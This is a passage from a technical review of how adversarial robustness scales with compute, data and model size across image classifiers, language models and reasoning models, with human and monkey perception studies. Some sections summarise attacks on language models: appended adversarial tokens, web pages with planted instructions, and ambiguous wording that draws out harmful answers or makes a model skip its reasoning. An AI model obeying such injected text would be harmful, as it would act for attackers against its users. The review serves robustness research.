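The fairest comparison is between ViT-B/2 and the ordinary WideResNet, which scored 70.69%, because both trained for 2,000 epochs on the same images. The transformer scored 0.6 points higher and used 21.85 billion operations per image, compared with 38.81 billion for the WideResNet. Some of that lead came from tuning, since ViT-B/2 scored 71.07% with the WideResNet's label smoothing and TRADES penalty weight, a lead of about 0.4 points. Wu and colleagues also used a different optimizer (the rule that updates the model's weights), but the same switch improved a WideResNet by only 0.1 points.

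The transformer from the largest run seems to lie above the scaling curve for WideResNets. The Chinchilla-style formula predicts about 73% for a WideResNet with 302 million parameters, 500 million examples and images of this quality, and the transformer scored nearly two points higher. The formula is usually closer, giving 70.5% for the WideResNet that scored 70.69%. Its predictions are also for a PGD attack slightly weaker than AutoAttack, so the true gap is probably a little wider.

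Part of ViT-L/2's lead over the WideResNet of Bartoldson and colleagues comes from extra compute. Wu and colleagues point out that ViT-L/2 has fewer parameters, 302 million against 366 million, but a transformer reuses its weights on every patch, so it can still need more compute. Training speeds suggest that ViT-L/2 needs roughly 70 billion operations per image, against about 53 billion for the WideResNet if its compute grows in proportion to its size. By the formula, a third more compute accounts for about 0.3 points of the 1.26-point lead. The rest of the lead is more impressive because the transformer had fewer distinct training images, of slightly lower quality.

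Longer training, by contrast, improved the transformer about as much as the formula predicts for the older architecture. Going from 2,000 to 10,000 epochs added 2.8 points to ViT-L/2, and the formula predicts 2.5 points for a WideResNet of the same size. So the new architecture shifted the scaling curve upward, and most of the remaining gain came from using more compute.

It is unclear whether the shift extends to the plateau. If transformers only use compute more efficiently, they will reach the same 90% plateau with less compute. If their irreducible loss is lower by the full present gap, the plateau moves to about 92%. Four runs at two sizes are not enough to distinguish these cases.

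For images of about this quality, the two plateau formulas level off at roughly 83% and 79%, so a sharper test is possible well below 90%. If a transformer passed those levels on similar images, it would show that they were limits of WideResNets and not of the data. This would take at least another four points. Wu and colleagues submitted their paper before Bartoldson and colleagues' larger and better image set was public, and they expect further gains from using it.

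### MeanSparse and the attack designed for it

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) raised the Bartoldson network's AutoAttack score from 73.71% to 75.28% without retraining. Each layer of a network outputs intermediate values, called features, grouped into channels. MeanSparse measures each channel's mean and standard deviation over the training set. If a feature then lies within a chosen fraction of a standard deviation of its channel's mean, the method replaces it with the mean; otherwise the feature is unchanged.

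The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the picture but give an attacker something to exploit. Clean accuracy fell only from 93.68% to 93.63%. On two other WideResNets, the measuring step took less than two minutes.

A real gain of 1.57 points with almost no extra compute would have clearly shifted the curve upward. By the fitted formula, a WideResNet needs about four times the compute to gain that much.

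But MeanSparse also interferes with robustness tests that use gradient-based attacks. Slightly changing a feature has no effect on the output while the feature stays inside the window, so these attacks lose some of the gradient information they rely on. Amini and colleagues acknowledge this and checked it on a small network, a ResNet-18. Under the gradient-free Square Attack, MeanSparse raised accuracy from 57.37% to 60.30%. Under an attack they designed specifically for MeanSparse, the unmodified network scored 51.56% and the modified one scored 53.56%, compared with 53.89% under ordinary PGD. Most of the improvement remained, at least on this network and against this attack.

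A later attack cut the record network's score with MeanSparse to 73.10%, below its score without MeanSparse. Both scores are upper estimates, so this doesn't prove that MeanSparse made the network worse. But it removes the evidence of an improvement, so there is no reason to count the result as progress along the curve or above it.

### A claimed 78% and its re-evaluation

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) reported a much larger jump. Their classifier receives several copies of each image, at resolutions from 32 down to 4 pixels across, with random noise and small shifts. It then combines predictions from several layers of the network, using a rule that limits the influence of any single layer. They reasoned that an attack that changes the final layer's prediction from dog to car often leaves the earlier layers' predictions unchanged.

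"Ensemble Everything Everywhere" reported about 72% accuracy under AutoAttack without adversarial training, and about 78% with a light form of it. The fitted formula predicts that a WideResNet would need more than a hundred times the compute of the 2024 record run to reach 78%. If the 78% figure was right, the scaling laws described an inefficient method and had little to do with robustness in general.

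The claim also had some independent support. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan altered images to fool their classifier, the changes often resembled the target class, as they tend to with robust networks.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the classifier from its released code and tested it with attacks suited to its design. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 62% under AutoAttack to 11% under these attacks. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, it fell from 48% to 14%.

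The re-evaluation used only 100 test images per dataset, but a sampling error of a few points can't explain a drop of 50 points. More seriously, the networks behind the 72% and 78% figures were not public, so the re-evaluation covers only a version without adversarial training. The 78% network may well have kept whatever robustness its adversarial training gave it, but there is no good evidence that it had more than that.

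The original version of the re-evaluation had a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the budget, which made the classifier look even weaker than it was. Fort found the bug, and the scores above come from the corrected version. A surprisingly low score therefore needs checking too, and the simplest check is to save the altered images and have a separate program confirm that each one is within the budget.

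### How much an AutoAttack score is worth

AutoAttack overstated the robustness of this classifier by about 50 points, but it is far more accurate on ordinary adversarially trained networks. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) retested the top ten CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench with a wider range of attacks. The Peng network lost only 0.1 points, from 71.10% to 71.00%, and a classifier that blends a robust network with an ordinary one lost about a point. The vision transformer's 74.97% is probably reliable too, since it comes from a standard architecture and standard TRADES training, with no added component that would hide gradients, but it would still be worth testing with independent attacks.

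Defences that add randomness or block gradients are harder to judge from the score alone. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a randomized group of networks that resisted standard PGD, but AutoAttack broke it about as easily as it broke the individual networks. AutoAttack did fail against Fort and Lakshminarayanan's classifier.

Researchers can check an evaluation in advance by running it on a classifier with known weaknesses. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues did this by modifying the classifier so that every test image was certain to have a harmful change within the budget. The original evaluation found such a change for only 60% of the images. Since it missed changes that were known to exist, its failure to find others was weak evidence that there were none.

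The history of earlier defences is also a reason to doubt sudden jumps in robustness. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues write that defences without a proof have all eventually failed, except those based on adversarial training. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern for image filters and attack detectors. A score several points above the scaling curve is therefore more likely to reflect a weak test than a breakthrough, unless attacks designed for that defence have failed to break it.

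The same caution applies to smaller gains from add-ons. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) changes the last step of existing robust networks, including the one from Bartoldson and colleagues, so that they classify an image by its distance from typical examples of each class. Wang reports improved robustness, but warns that the design hides gradients and that standard attacks would overestimate its robustness. Wang therefore uses a purpose-built set of attacks, but tests on only a quarter of the images, which Wang estimates raises scores by about half a point. A tailored attack lowered MeanSparse's score by 2.2 points, so other researchers need to test an add-on's gain of that size before it can count against the forecast.

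## Scaling experiments on other datasets and kinds of model

The CIFAR-10 forecast describes one training method on one set of very small images. If robustness flattens for a general reason, it should also flatten on larger images and in other kinds of model. Researchers have run scaling experiments on full-size photographs, language models and models that reason before they answer, but few of these experiments use the same kind of attack as the CIFAR-10 benchmark.

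### Adversarial training on ImageNet

ImageNet-1K has about 1.28 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes. Networks usually receive them at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers per image, 49 times as many as in a CIFAR-10 image. The standard ℓ∞ budget is 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 budget.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained vision transformers with up to a billion parameters on as many as a billion images. Ordinary adversarial training would have taken too much compute at that size, so they did most of the training on shrunken images, 112 by 112 pixels or smaller, with attacks of one or two steps. They finished with a short stage on full-size images with three-step attacks. On their smallest network, this final stage raised robust accuracy from 39.3% to 52.5%. The largest datasets came from the web and had captions instead of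 class labels, so the researchers trained the network to match each image with its caption, as encoded by a fixed, pretrained text model.

They measured most of their scaling steps with a 20-step PGD attack:

| Network | Training images | Compute (10^19 FLOPs) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1K | 0.5 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-1K | 1.7 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
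| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-1K | 5.7 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | with ImageNet-21K (13 million) | 1.7 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | the same, longer training | 3.4 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | the same, longer training | 8.1 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | with LAION-400M (400 million) | 8.8 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | with DataComp-1B (1.3 billion) | 38.6 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

The best scores do not flatten as compute increases. They rise by about 8.5 points per tenfold increase in compute between 1.7 and 8.8 units, and by about 9.3 points between 8.8 and 38.6 units. The fitted CIFAR-10 curve rises by only about four points per tenfold increase over a similar range.

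Part of the difference is that ImageNet networks still make many ordinary mistakes, and fixing those raises robust accuracy too. Between the smallest run and the largest, clean accuracy rose by 10 points and robust accuracy by 16. Among the images that the network labels correctly without an attack, the share it still labels correctly under attack rose from about 72% to 82%, so robustness did improve, but by less than the rise in robust accuracy. The datasets also differ in size, variety and quality, so these rates don't isolate the effect of compute.

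The plateau in the three runs on ImageNet-1K alone was a practical limit caused by too little data. In those runs, replacing ViT-L with ViT-H more than tripled the compute but added only 0.2 points. On ImageNet-21K with longer training, the same change of model added 2.2 points, and with a billion web images the larger network passed 68%. A researcher who had scaled up only the model might have reported a ceiling near 55%. The CIFAR-10 forecast is less prone to this mistake because its formula has a separate term for the amount of data, but that term was fitted to synthetic images and can't predict the effect of images from a different source.

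Wang and colleagues added a brief training stage at 336 by 336 pixels for their record networks, then tested them with AutoAttack on 5,000 images. ViT-H/14 scored 69.8% and ViT-g/14, with a billion parameters, scored 71.0%, compared with 59.6% for the previous best network. Both had a clean accuracy of 83.9%, so ViT-g/14's 1.2-point advantage over ViT-H/14 came entirely from resisting more attacks. ViT-g/14 also scored 70.4% under ℓ2 attacks, 14.2 points above the best earlier result, although it had been trained only against ℓ∞ attacks.

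ViT-g/14 took about 12 times as much compute as the previous best model. The researchers estimate that without their shortcuts it would have taken about 250 times as much. If that larger run had reached the same score, the older training method would have gained just under five points per tenfold increase in compute, close to the CIFAR-10 rate. Much of ImageNet's apparent advantage may therefore come from using a more efficient recipe on a benchmark where little large-scale training had been done before.

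In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) reached 71.54% under AutoAttack on ImageNet-1K, half a point above the 2024 record. The gain is small, but the two records used different training recipes, so they don't show how robustness scales. Wu, Huang and colleagues also found that the training loss began to oscillate at scale and led to adversarial overfitting. This means a network keeps becoming more robust on its training images but not on new ones. They changed the training strategy to reduce the overfitting. Without that change, the instability could have been mistaken for a ceiling on robustness.

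The record is even lower on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. RobustBench lists a best robust accuracy of 42.67%, from a WideResNet trained in 2023 with 50 million synthetic images. A network of the same design, trained with the same number of synthetic images, scored 70.69% on CIFAR-10, so any ceiling probably varies by dataset. Nobody had beaten the CIFAR-100 record on the leaderboard by April 2026. However, the newer entries are add-ons, mixtures of robust and ordinary networks, and modified or less compute-intensive training methods. None of them trained a larger robust network on more images, so the lack of a new record is little evidence about scaling.

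### Data and model size across 36 existing models

Instead of training new networks, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 existing vision models on ImageNet pictures. The models' training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The researchers measured attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of initially correct answers that an attack turns into wrong ones, averaged it over six categories of test, and fitted two formulas:

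$$\text{ASR} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10}(\text{images}), \qquad \text{ASR} = 141.18 - 13.39\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

A tenfold increase in training data is associated with a fall of about 3.2 percentage points in attack success, and a tenfold increase in parameters with a fall of about 13.4 points. But larger models also tend to be trained on more data, so each of these separate estimates includes some of the other factor's effect. When the researchers fitted both factors together, the estimated fall shrank to 0.46 points for data but only to 12.5 points for parameters.

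Even these figures are correlations among models that differ in many other ways. The best model, DINOv2-G, had an attack success rate of 10.3%, although the size formula predicts about 20% and the data formula about 30%. Its developers trained it on 142 million carefully selected images. Two models trained on roughly 155 times as many did almost as well. Comparisons within a family of models are more convincing, and they generally show the same trend. Larger DINOv2 models were more robust than smaller ones trained on the same data, and CLIP models, which are trained on captioned web images, were almost always more robust when they had more data.

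Extending the size formula leads to an absurd result. It reaches zero attack success when

$$\log_{10}(\text{parameters}) = \frac{141.18}{13.39} \approx 10.54$$

which is about 3.5 × 10^10 parameters, only 12 times the size of the largest model in the study. Beyond that point the predicted success rate is negative. The data formula reaches zero at about 4 × 10^17 images. Neither figure is a forecast of perfect robustness. A straight line on a logarithmic scale has no floor, so it can no more reveal a ceiling on robustness than the power law that Debenedetti and colleagues fitted on CIFAR-10.

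The tests are also much milder than AutoAttack. They include random shifts in colour and brightness, patterned masks over the image, changes to objects in the scene, ordinary corruptions such as blur and noise, and artistic versions of familiar objects. Many of these changes are easy to see, and the study puts no limit on their size, but they aren't chosen to do the most damage to a particular model. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept about half of its correct answers under these tests, whereas a worst-case attack limited to small changes typically leaves an undefended network with almost none. Zimmerli and colleagues propose using gradient-based attacks to check whether the trends hold.

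Their results do show that robustness to visible changes could still improve. Six people saw pictures under one of the most damaging masks and labelled more than 93% of them correctly at every opacity. At the highest opacity, the best of the five models in that comparison misclassified about 13% of the pictures that people labelled correctly. Most of those pictures still matched their labels, so invalid images can't explain the models' remaining errors there.

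### Attack and defence compute in language models

An attack on a language model usually adds text instead of altering pixel values. The attacker's budget is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) they may add and the compute they have for choosing them. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, measured how much compute the attacker and the defender each need.

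The researchers used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Six of the seven tasks were classification: detecting spam, judging whether a film review is positive, assessing the helpfulness and the harmlessness of replies, checking whether two passwords match, and comparing the lengths of two words. The seventh tested whether chat models refuse harmful requests. In the main experiments, the attacker appended 10 or 25 tokens, chosen at random or by a search for the ones that misled the model most. The added text could not change the right answer on two of the classification tasks, and the researchers checked samples from the other four by hand.

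Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on the word-length task size made no difference. Size mattered less for the Qwen2.5 classifiers, though larger Qwen2.5 chat models were consistently better at refusing harmful requests. Howe and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which larger models learn from more efficiently.

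Adversarial training worked far more reliably. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 of the attacked texts to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and clean examples. Five rounds cut attack success on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds than small ones to reach a given attack success rate, but they used more compute overall because each round required more.

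To compare attack with defence, Howe and colleagues asked how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after the defender has spent a given amount on adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic scales the answer is roughly a straight line, so

$$\text{attack compute} \propto (\text{defence compute})^{s}$$

where s is the slope of the line. A slope of 1 would mean that the attacker has to double its spending whenever the defender does. If the slope were 0.5, a defender who spent four times as much would force the attacker to spend only twice as much. The measured slopes were below 1 for every model size, so when both sides double their compute, the attacker gains.

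The researchers still think the defender could gain the advantage in the long run. Each model size has its own line, and the lines for larger models are higher, so a larger model takes more compute to attack after the same amount of compute is used on adversarial training. A defender can therefore switch to a larger model as well as train for longer. If the lines keep rising with model size, the attacker could eventually need more compute than the defender, even though every line has a slope below 1.

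This is a reasonable argument, but it depends on a trend continuing beyond the models tested. The comparison also counts only the compute spent on adversarial training, and a larger model takes more compute to pretrain and run. The defender only has to train the model once, though, while the attacker has to spend compute again on each text. New attacks are a more serious difficulty. Models trained against text added at the end of a prompt were somewhat robust to text inserted slightly earlier, and larger models were more so, but the robustness did not carry over reliably to text added at the beginning for models of any size.

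The lines don't show whether perfect robustness is possible, because they give the compute required for a 2% success rate, not the lowest rate that training could reach. As with images, a failed attack is also weak evidence of perfect robustness, because there are far too many possible strings to test.

### More computation at the time of answering

A reasoning model can use extra compute when it answers by working through more intermediate steps first. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes models harder to attack. They let two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reason for longer, with no adversarial training for the tasks tested.

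Many of the tasks had one clear right answer. In one set, the model had to solve a mathematical problem and ignore a marked stretch of text, where the attacker could write almost anything to try to make it answer 42. In another, it had to answer a question using a web page in which the attacker had planted false instructions. On tasks like these, the attack success rate often fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. Sometimes it rose first, because a model needs some reasoning to do what the attacker wants, such as giving the correct answer plus one.

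More reasoning didn't reliably help with requests for harmful information. Automated attackers often found wording that made it unclear whether an answer would break the rules, and their success rate then didn't fall however long the model reasoned. Human graders often disagreed about these cases too. This resembles a label limit, since a model can't always match the right answer when people disagree about what it is.

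Zaremba and colleagues say that a model can respond safely under attack only if it can separate instructions from other material, there are rules about what is allowed, it knows those rules, and it can apply them to unfamiliar cases. Their experiments concern only the last requirement. OpenAI's short announcement of the work, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), adds that attackers could sometimes trick a model into skipping its reasoning or wasting it. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found that longer reasoning also makes smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 more robust, but makes them less robust if attackers can see the reasoning steps.

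The results on altered images were much weaker. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 with vision on Attack-Bard, a set of 200 images with perturbations of up to 16/255 that its creators had computed on other models. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, a project led by Bartoldson, that longer reasoning lowered attack success only from 46% to 39%, where it levelled off. They propose that extra reasoning helps mainly when training has already prepared a model for something like the attacked input. Otherwise, a model that has misread the picture will just reason from the wrong description.

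They tested this on Attack-Bard by asking vision-language models to classify the pictures with and without reasoning first:

| Model | Adversarial training | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | none | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | light | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | extensive | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | none | 27.0% | 27.5% |
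| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | none | 13.0% | 18.0% |

The three LLaVA models chose among 30 answers and the two large models among 1,000, so only the gains are comparable between the groups. McDonald and colleagues report a significant gain for only the two adversarially trained models, but they used a strict threshold of p < 0.01. At the more common 0.05, the gains for LLaVA-v1.5 (p = 0.042) and the Qwen model (p = 0.013) would also have been significant. Reasoning corrected a net 13 images for LLaVA-v1.5 and 22 for Delta2, and with only 200 images that difference could easily be chance. The comparison shows fairly clearly that adversarial training helped more than reasoning or size. Delta2 without reasoning scored 17 points higher than LLaVA-v1.5 with reasoning.

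Attacks with full access to the model gave better evidence for the hypothesis. The researchers used a very large budget, 64/255, and made the model spend more compute by repeating a defensive instruction in the prompt. For Delta2, five repetitions raised the average number of steps that a successful attack needed from 25 to 63. For LLaVA-v1.5, the number rose only from 6 to 7. With a smaller budget of 16/255, the number for FARE-LLaVA rose from 19 to 27. These figures show only that successful attacks took longer. Some successful attacks on Delta2 also visibly turned a ball into a cube, so they succeeded partly by changing what the picture showed.

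McDonald and colleagues then tried InternVL 3.5, a reasoning model with 20 billion parameters. Letting it reason for thousands of tokens per image produced a significant gain only after they adversarially trained the part of the model that processes images. For one altered photograph of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the snout came up 28 times in the retrained model's reasoning and four times in the original model's. The original model concluded that the snout was absent and gave the wrong answer.

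### Which of the curves level off

The clearest plateau is for attacks on o1 with altered images, which level off at a 39% success rate. The InternVL experiment suggests that this kind of plateau occurs in models with a fragile image encoder, so it is probably a practical limit. Extra reasoning also stopped reducing attack success on ambiguous requests, but that was partly due to the rules themselves. The plateau for larger networks on ImageNet-1K disappeared when researchers added data.

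In other experiments, robustness improved slowly or unevenly with scale. More training data alone made little difference across the 36 vision models, and more parameters alone did not reliably protect language models. Adversarial training on ImageNet and repeated adversarial training of language models both continued to improve robustness at the largest scales tested. On clear-cut text tasks, longer reasoning often reduced attack success to nearly zero, at least against the attacks the researchers tried.

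None of these studies is enough to determine whether worst-case robustness flattens below 100%. The ImageNet runs come closest, but they cover less than a hundredfold range of compute, and the model, the data and the length of training all change together. Separating a constant term from a slow decline would take a grid of runs that varies each of these independently, as Bartoldson and colleagues did on CIFAR-10. No one has trained such a grid on larger images, so the numerical evidence for a ceiling near 90% comes only from CIFAR-10.

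## Experiments on whether people withstand the same perturbations

The CIFAR-10 benchmark scores answers against the original labels, so if people also misread some of the altered images, part of the gap between today's networks' accuracy and 100% comes from the test. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this on a small scale in 2024. Other researchers have tested people on larger photographs, and one group has run adversarial attacks on recording sites in a monkey's brain.

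### The 2024 test on CIFAR-10

Under AutoAttack, the record network of 2024 misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team looked at the altered versions of these images at their own pace, chose one of the ten classes for each, and rated their confidence as low or high. They then labelled the unaltered versions. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can interpret pictures, labelled only the altered versions.

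The team called an altered image valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one judge gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images (about 280), the network and most of the judges gave the same wrong answer. In the examples the team published, the attack seemed to have added features of a bird, deer or dog that were absent from the original photograph. The rest of the invalid images showed no clear object.

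On average, the three people labelled about 1,675 of the 2,629 images correctly, or 63.7%. To estimate human accuracy on the whole test set, the team assumed that people would get the other 7,371 images right, as the network had:

$$\frac{7371 + 1675}{10000} \approx 90.46\%$$

GPT-4 labelled 44.12% of the 2,629 images correctly, which gives 85.31% by the same method. The team also rescored the network and the people without the invalid images. Their published averages imply this breakdown:

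| Test images | Number | Network correct | Average person correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network right under attack | 7,371 | 7,371 | 7,371 (assumed) |
| Network wrong, image valid | 1,902 | 0 | about 1,574 |
| Network wrong, image invalid | 727 | 0 | about 101 |
| All images | 10,000 | 73.71% | 90.46% |
| All except invalid images | 9,273 | 79.49% | 96.46% |

Invalid images therefore account for about 7 of the 26 points the network loses. The other 19 come from images that still showed their original class, at least by the team's rule.

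### How far the human figure supports the forecast

Three colleagues from one research group are a tiny sample and not an independent one. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and have put some of the images online as a quiz so others can add to the estimate.

People also misread some of these images without any attack. The set is hard, since it includes 632 pictures that the network got wrong even when they were unaltered. The paper reports that people's average score was 25% lower on the altered images than on the clean versions. They therefore scored about 89% on the clean versions if the drop is in percentage points, or about 85% if it is relative. That is roughly 300 to 400 mistakes on the clean images, compared with about 950 on the altered ones, so the attack accounts for about six of the 9.5 percentage points that people lose. The remaining errors needn't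 limit a classifier, because the best ordinary networks label more than 99% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly.

The 90.46% figure probably overstates human robustness. People would surely misread a few of the 7,371 images that the team counted as correct. More importantly, the attack targeted the network, and an attacker who could compute gradients through a person's visual system would presumably cause more errors. Bartoldson and colleagues say in a footnote that their figures don't show how people would perform against attacks aimed at humans.

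The set of invalid images also depends on the network, because AutoAttack computes different changes for each network. The team examined only the images the network got wrong. An attack may have turned some of the other 7,371 images into something else while the network kept giving the old label, which the benchmark counts as a success. Removing invalid images only from the failures can only raise the score, so 79.49% is probably somewhat too high.

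The human estimate of 90.46% is within a point of the forecast plateau of 89.8%. The test supports a label limit at a budget of 8/255, but the match is probably a coincidence, because the human estimate depends on the network's failure rate. People's estimated loss of accuracy is that failure rate, 26.3%, multiplied by their own error rate on the failures, 36.3%. If a network failed on only 15% of images, the same human error rate would give an estimate of 94.6%. The estimate would stay at 90.46% only if people misread 64% of that network's failures. The team's count of invalid images also implies a different limit, 92.7%, because 727 of the 10,000 images failed the validity rule.

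Repeating the count on a more robust network would be a better test. If invalid images cause the plateau, they should make up nearly all the failures of a network that scores close to 90%. They made up 28% of the 2024 network's failures.

Invalid images could plausibly raise the fitted floor through adversarial training, which also uses attacked pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse that the ten-step training attack turned into something between a horse and a dog. Training a network to call such a picture a horse is similar to training it on a wrong label, which could stop the loss from falling to zero. They don't measure how often this happens.

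### Perturbations from ordinary networks

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested 38 people on changes of 32/255, four times the CIFAR-10 budget. They computed each change on ten ordinary networks at once, adding a layer that blurred the picture roughly as the human eye does. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then high-contrast patterns interrupted visual processing. People then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

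Because any added noise might make a briefly shown picture harder to recognise, the researchers also tested the same perturbation upside down, which hardly affected the networks. People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what appears to be the same experiment and puts the increase in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points. Elsayed and colleagues also used pictures for which neither answer was right, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog" when the choices were "cat" and "dog". People chose the class the perturbation targeted more often than chance.

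With unlimited viewing time, the changes generally didn't alter what people saw. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. The visual cortex has many feedback connections that their networks lacked, and these may make people more robust when they have time to look. Or people may still be vulnerable, but to attacks that nobody can compute using networks without such connections. Human vision would prove that much greater robustness is possible only if the first explanation is correct.

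Veerabadran and colleagues used smaller changes, from 2 to 16 levels out of 255, and let people look for as long as they liked. In one experiment, 389 people saw pairs of pictures made from the same photograph. For example, they might see two pictures of an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and be asked which looked more like a cat. With changes of 2 levels, people picked the expected picture on 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A neural network that was not used to compute the changes picked it on 85.3%.

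The bias in people's choices between near-identical pictures grew with the size of the change. But when people had to name the class of a single altered image, they made relatively few errors, even at 16 levels. This suggests that changes computed on ordinary networks produce few invalid images, even at twice the CIFAR-10 budget, although these photographs were much larger than CIFAR-10 images.

Forced choices can exaggerate the agreement between people and networks. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people could anticipate how networks would label many kinds of adversarial image, including collages and patterns like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that this agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and images. Much of it seemed to come from educated guesses based on colour and other superficial features. It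 fell almost to chance when the researchers controlled for the choice of images and answers. The omelette experiment is less open to this objection because people saw the same pair under both questions and their choices changed with the question.

### Perturbations from robust networks

Robust networks are much better than ordinary ones for finding image changes that affect people. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) computed perturbations on four versions of a ResNet-50, one trained ordinarily and three trained adversarially with increasing ℓ2 budgets. They recruited 119 people online, showed each picture for 200 milliseconds, and offered nine answers, such as dog, bird and crab.

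Perturbations with an ℓ2 length of 30 from a network trained at a budget of 3 led people to choose a class other than the original about 90% of the time. When the perturbations targeted a particular wrong class, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same length from the ordinary network had very little effect. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so brief exposure can't easily explain the result.

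These changes were larger than the usual benchmark budgets allow. Each picture consisted of 150,528 numbers, so a change of length 30 is equivalent to shifting every number by about 20/255. An attacker using the full budget of 8/255 would reach a length of only 12.2. People began to choose the attacker's class more than 10% of the time at a length of about 9, which is below that maximum. Gaziv and colleagues also found that disrupting people typically took a change about twice as large as the one that equally disrupted a second robust network.

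A change of length 30 is also enough to draw a new object. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple using a change of length 19, so it is unsurprising that some change of length 30 can mislead people. Gaziv and colleagues showed that a robust network can find one automatically from many different starting pictures. Blending the picture with a photograph of the target class, within the same length limit, did not mislead people.

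*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) also examined successful attacks on the multi-resolution classifier of Fort and Lakshminarayanan, with changes limited to the benchmark's own budget of 8/255. People, like the classifier, overwhelmingly took an altered house for a road and consistently took an altered sea for a mountain. Because these examples were selected, they can't show how common such cases are, but they make it less likely that the invalid images of 2024 were specific to one network or three judges.

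The same image can mislead a person and a network even if they draw the line between classes in different places. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 60 people labelled images designed to make pairs of robust networks disagree. Each network's answers matched an individual person's choices only about half the time, which is chance, while the majority answer of other people matched that person's choices about 86% of the time. Even a robust network makes many mistakes that people don't share.

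### Neurons in a monkey's visual cortex

In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022), Guo, Lee and colleagues attacked a visual system more directly. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the brain's object recognition pathway. Each day they fitted a network to the recordings, used it to compute perturbations, and showed the monkey the perturbed images. They then refitted the network to the new responses and repeated the cycle for six days.

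The researchers measured the sensitivity of a site in the monkey's brain as the largest change in its response that a perturbation of a given length could cause, divided by the normal variation in its response across unaltered pictures. Units near the output of an ordinary ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's sites, while units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the sites. The comparison favours the monkey, because the researchers could compute attacks on the artificial units directly but had to use an imperfect model of the brain to compute attacks on the sites. Better attacks could only raise the estimate of the sites' sensitivity.

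The effects began with very small changes. A perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 1 is smaller than the change needed to turn one pixel from black to white. At that length, 50 people who tried to tell altered pictures from originals were right 51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. At an average length of about 4, a perturbation could make a site respond as strongly to pictures from its least preferred category as it normally did to those from its most preferred one.

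This weakens the common argument that the brain proves that far more robust vision is possible, but doesn't refute it, because a site's response is not a decision about what the picture shows. Guo and colleagues suggest that the brain may correct errors by combining many neurons, or that primates' object recognition may be less robust than it appears. Recordings from individual sites can't distinguish between these explanations.

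### Classifiers that ignore real changes

A classifier can also be too stable. Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. A classifier trained to ignore every change of that size will still call the picture a 3. They call this excessive invariance, and define the smallest change that gives an image x a different true class as

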